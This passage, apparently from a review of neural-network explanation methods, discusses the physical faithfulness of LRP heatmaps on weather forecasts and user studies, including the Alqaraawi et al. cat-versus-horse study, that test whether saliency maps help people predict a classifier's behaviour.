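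They also found that, for most methods, agreement with the matching reference was worst in the stable regions, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its derivatives are wrong. The explanation of an accurate prediction may therefore not make physical sense, even if it describes the network faithfully.

Higgs and colleagues doubt that pixel-flipping suits weather data, because changing one variable alone can violate physical balances. They suggest changing coherent groups of variables together. Exact references like theirs require exact equations, which real weather models don't have.

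### Do the heatmaps help people?

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), in which 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a VGG-16 classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's results. Half of them also saw LRP heatmaps ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) for the examples, but not for the photograph itself.

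People who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't ($p = 0.045$), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Confidence was about the same in all groups. The heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features people mentioned with heatmaps and 55% without them.

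Alqaraawi and colleagues chose photographs of six correct detections, four false alarms and four misses, which makes the overall scores look even weaker. Someone who always answered "yes, it will detect one" would have been right on ten of the 14, or 71%. Participants couldn't have known this mix, but they tended to assume that the classifier would be correct. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of the correct detections, 47% of the false alarms and 37% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures for the errors, also below half.

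A heatmap shows where the evidence is, so it helps little when the classifier fails to find an animal. It also can't show the effect of contrast or lighting, which are properties of the whole picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps may draw attention away from such properties.

The study doesn't show whether the small gain came from faithful heatmaps. This alpha-beta setting failed the randomization and two-class tests, and the experiment had no control group that saw other images, such as the output of an edge detector. People might have done equally well with any picture that outlined the animal.

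In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared users' opinions, their performance on tasks and mathematical measures as ways to evaluate saliency maps, in a study with 166 people. They call the choice among these an open question. The study covered LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation but not LRP, so the best evidence that LRP is useful to people is still a gain of about six percentage points on cats and horses.
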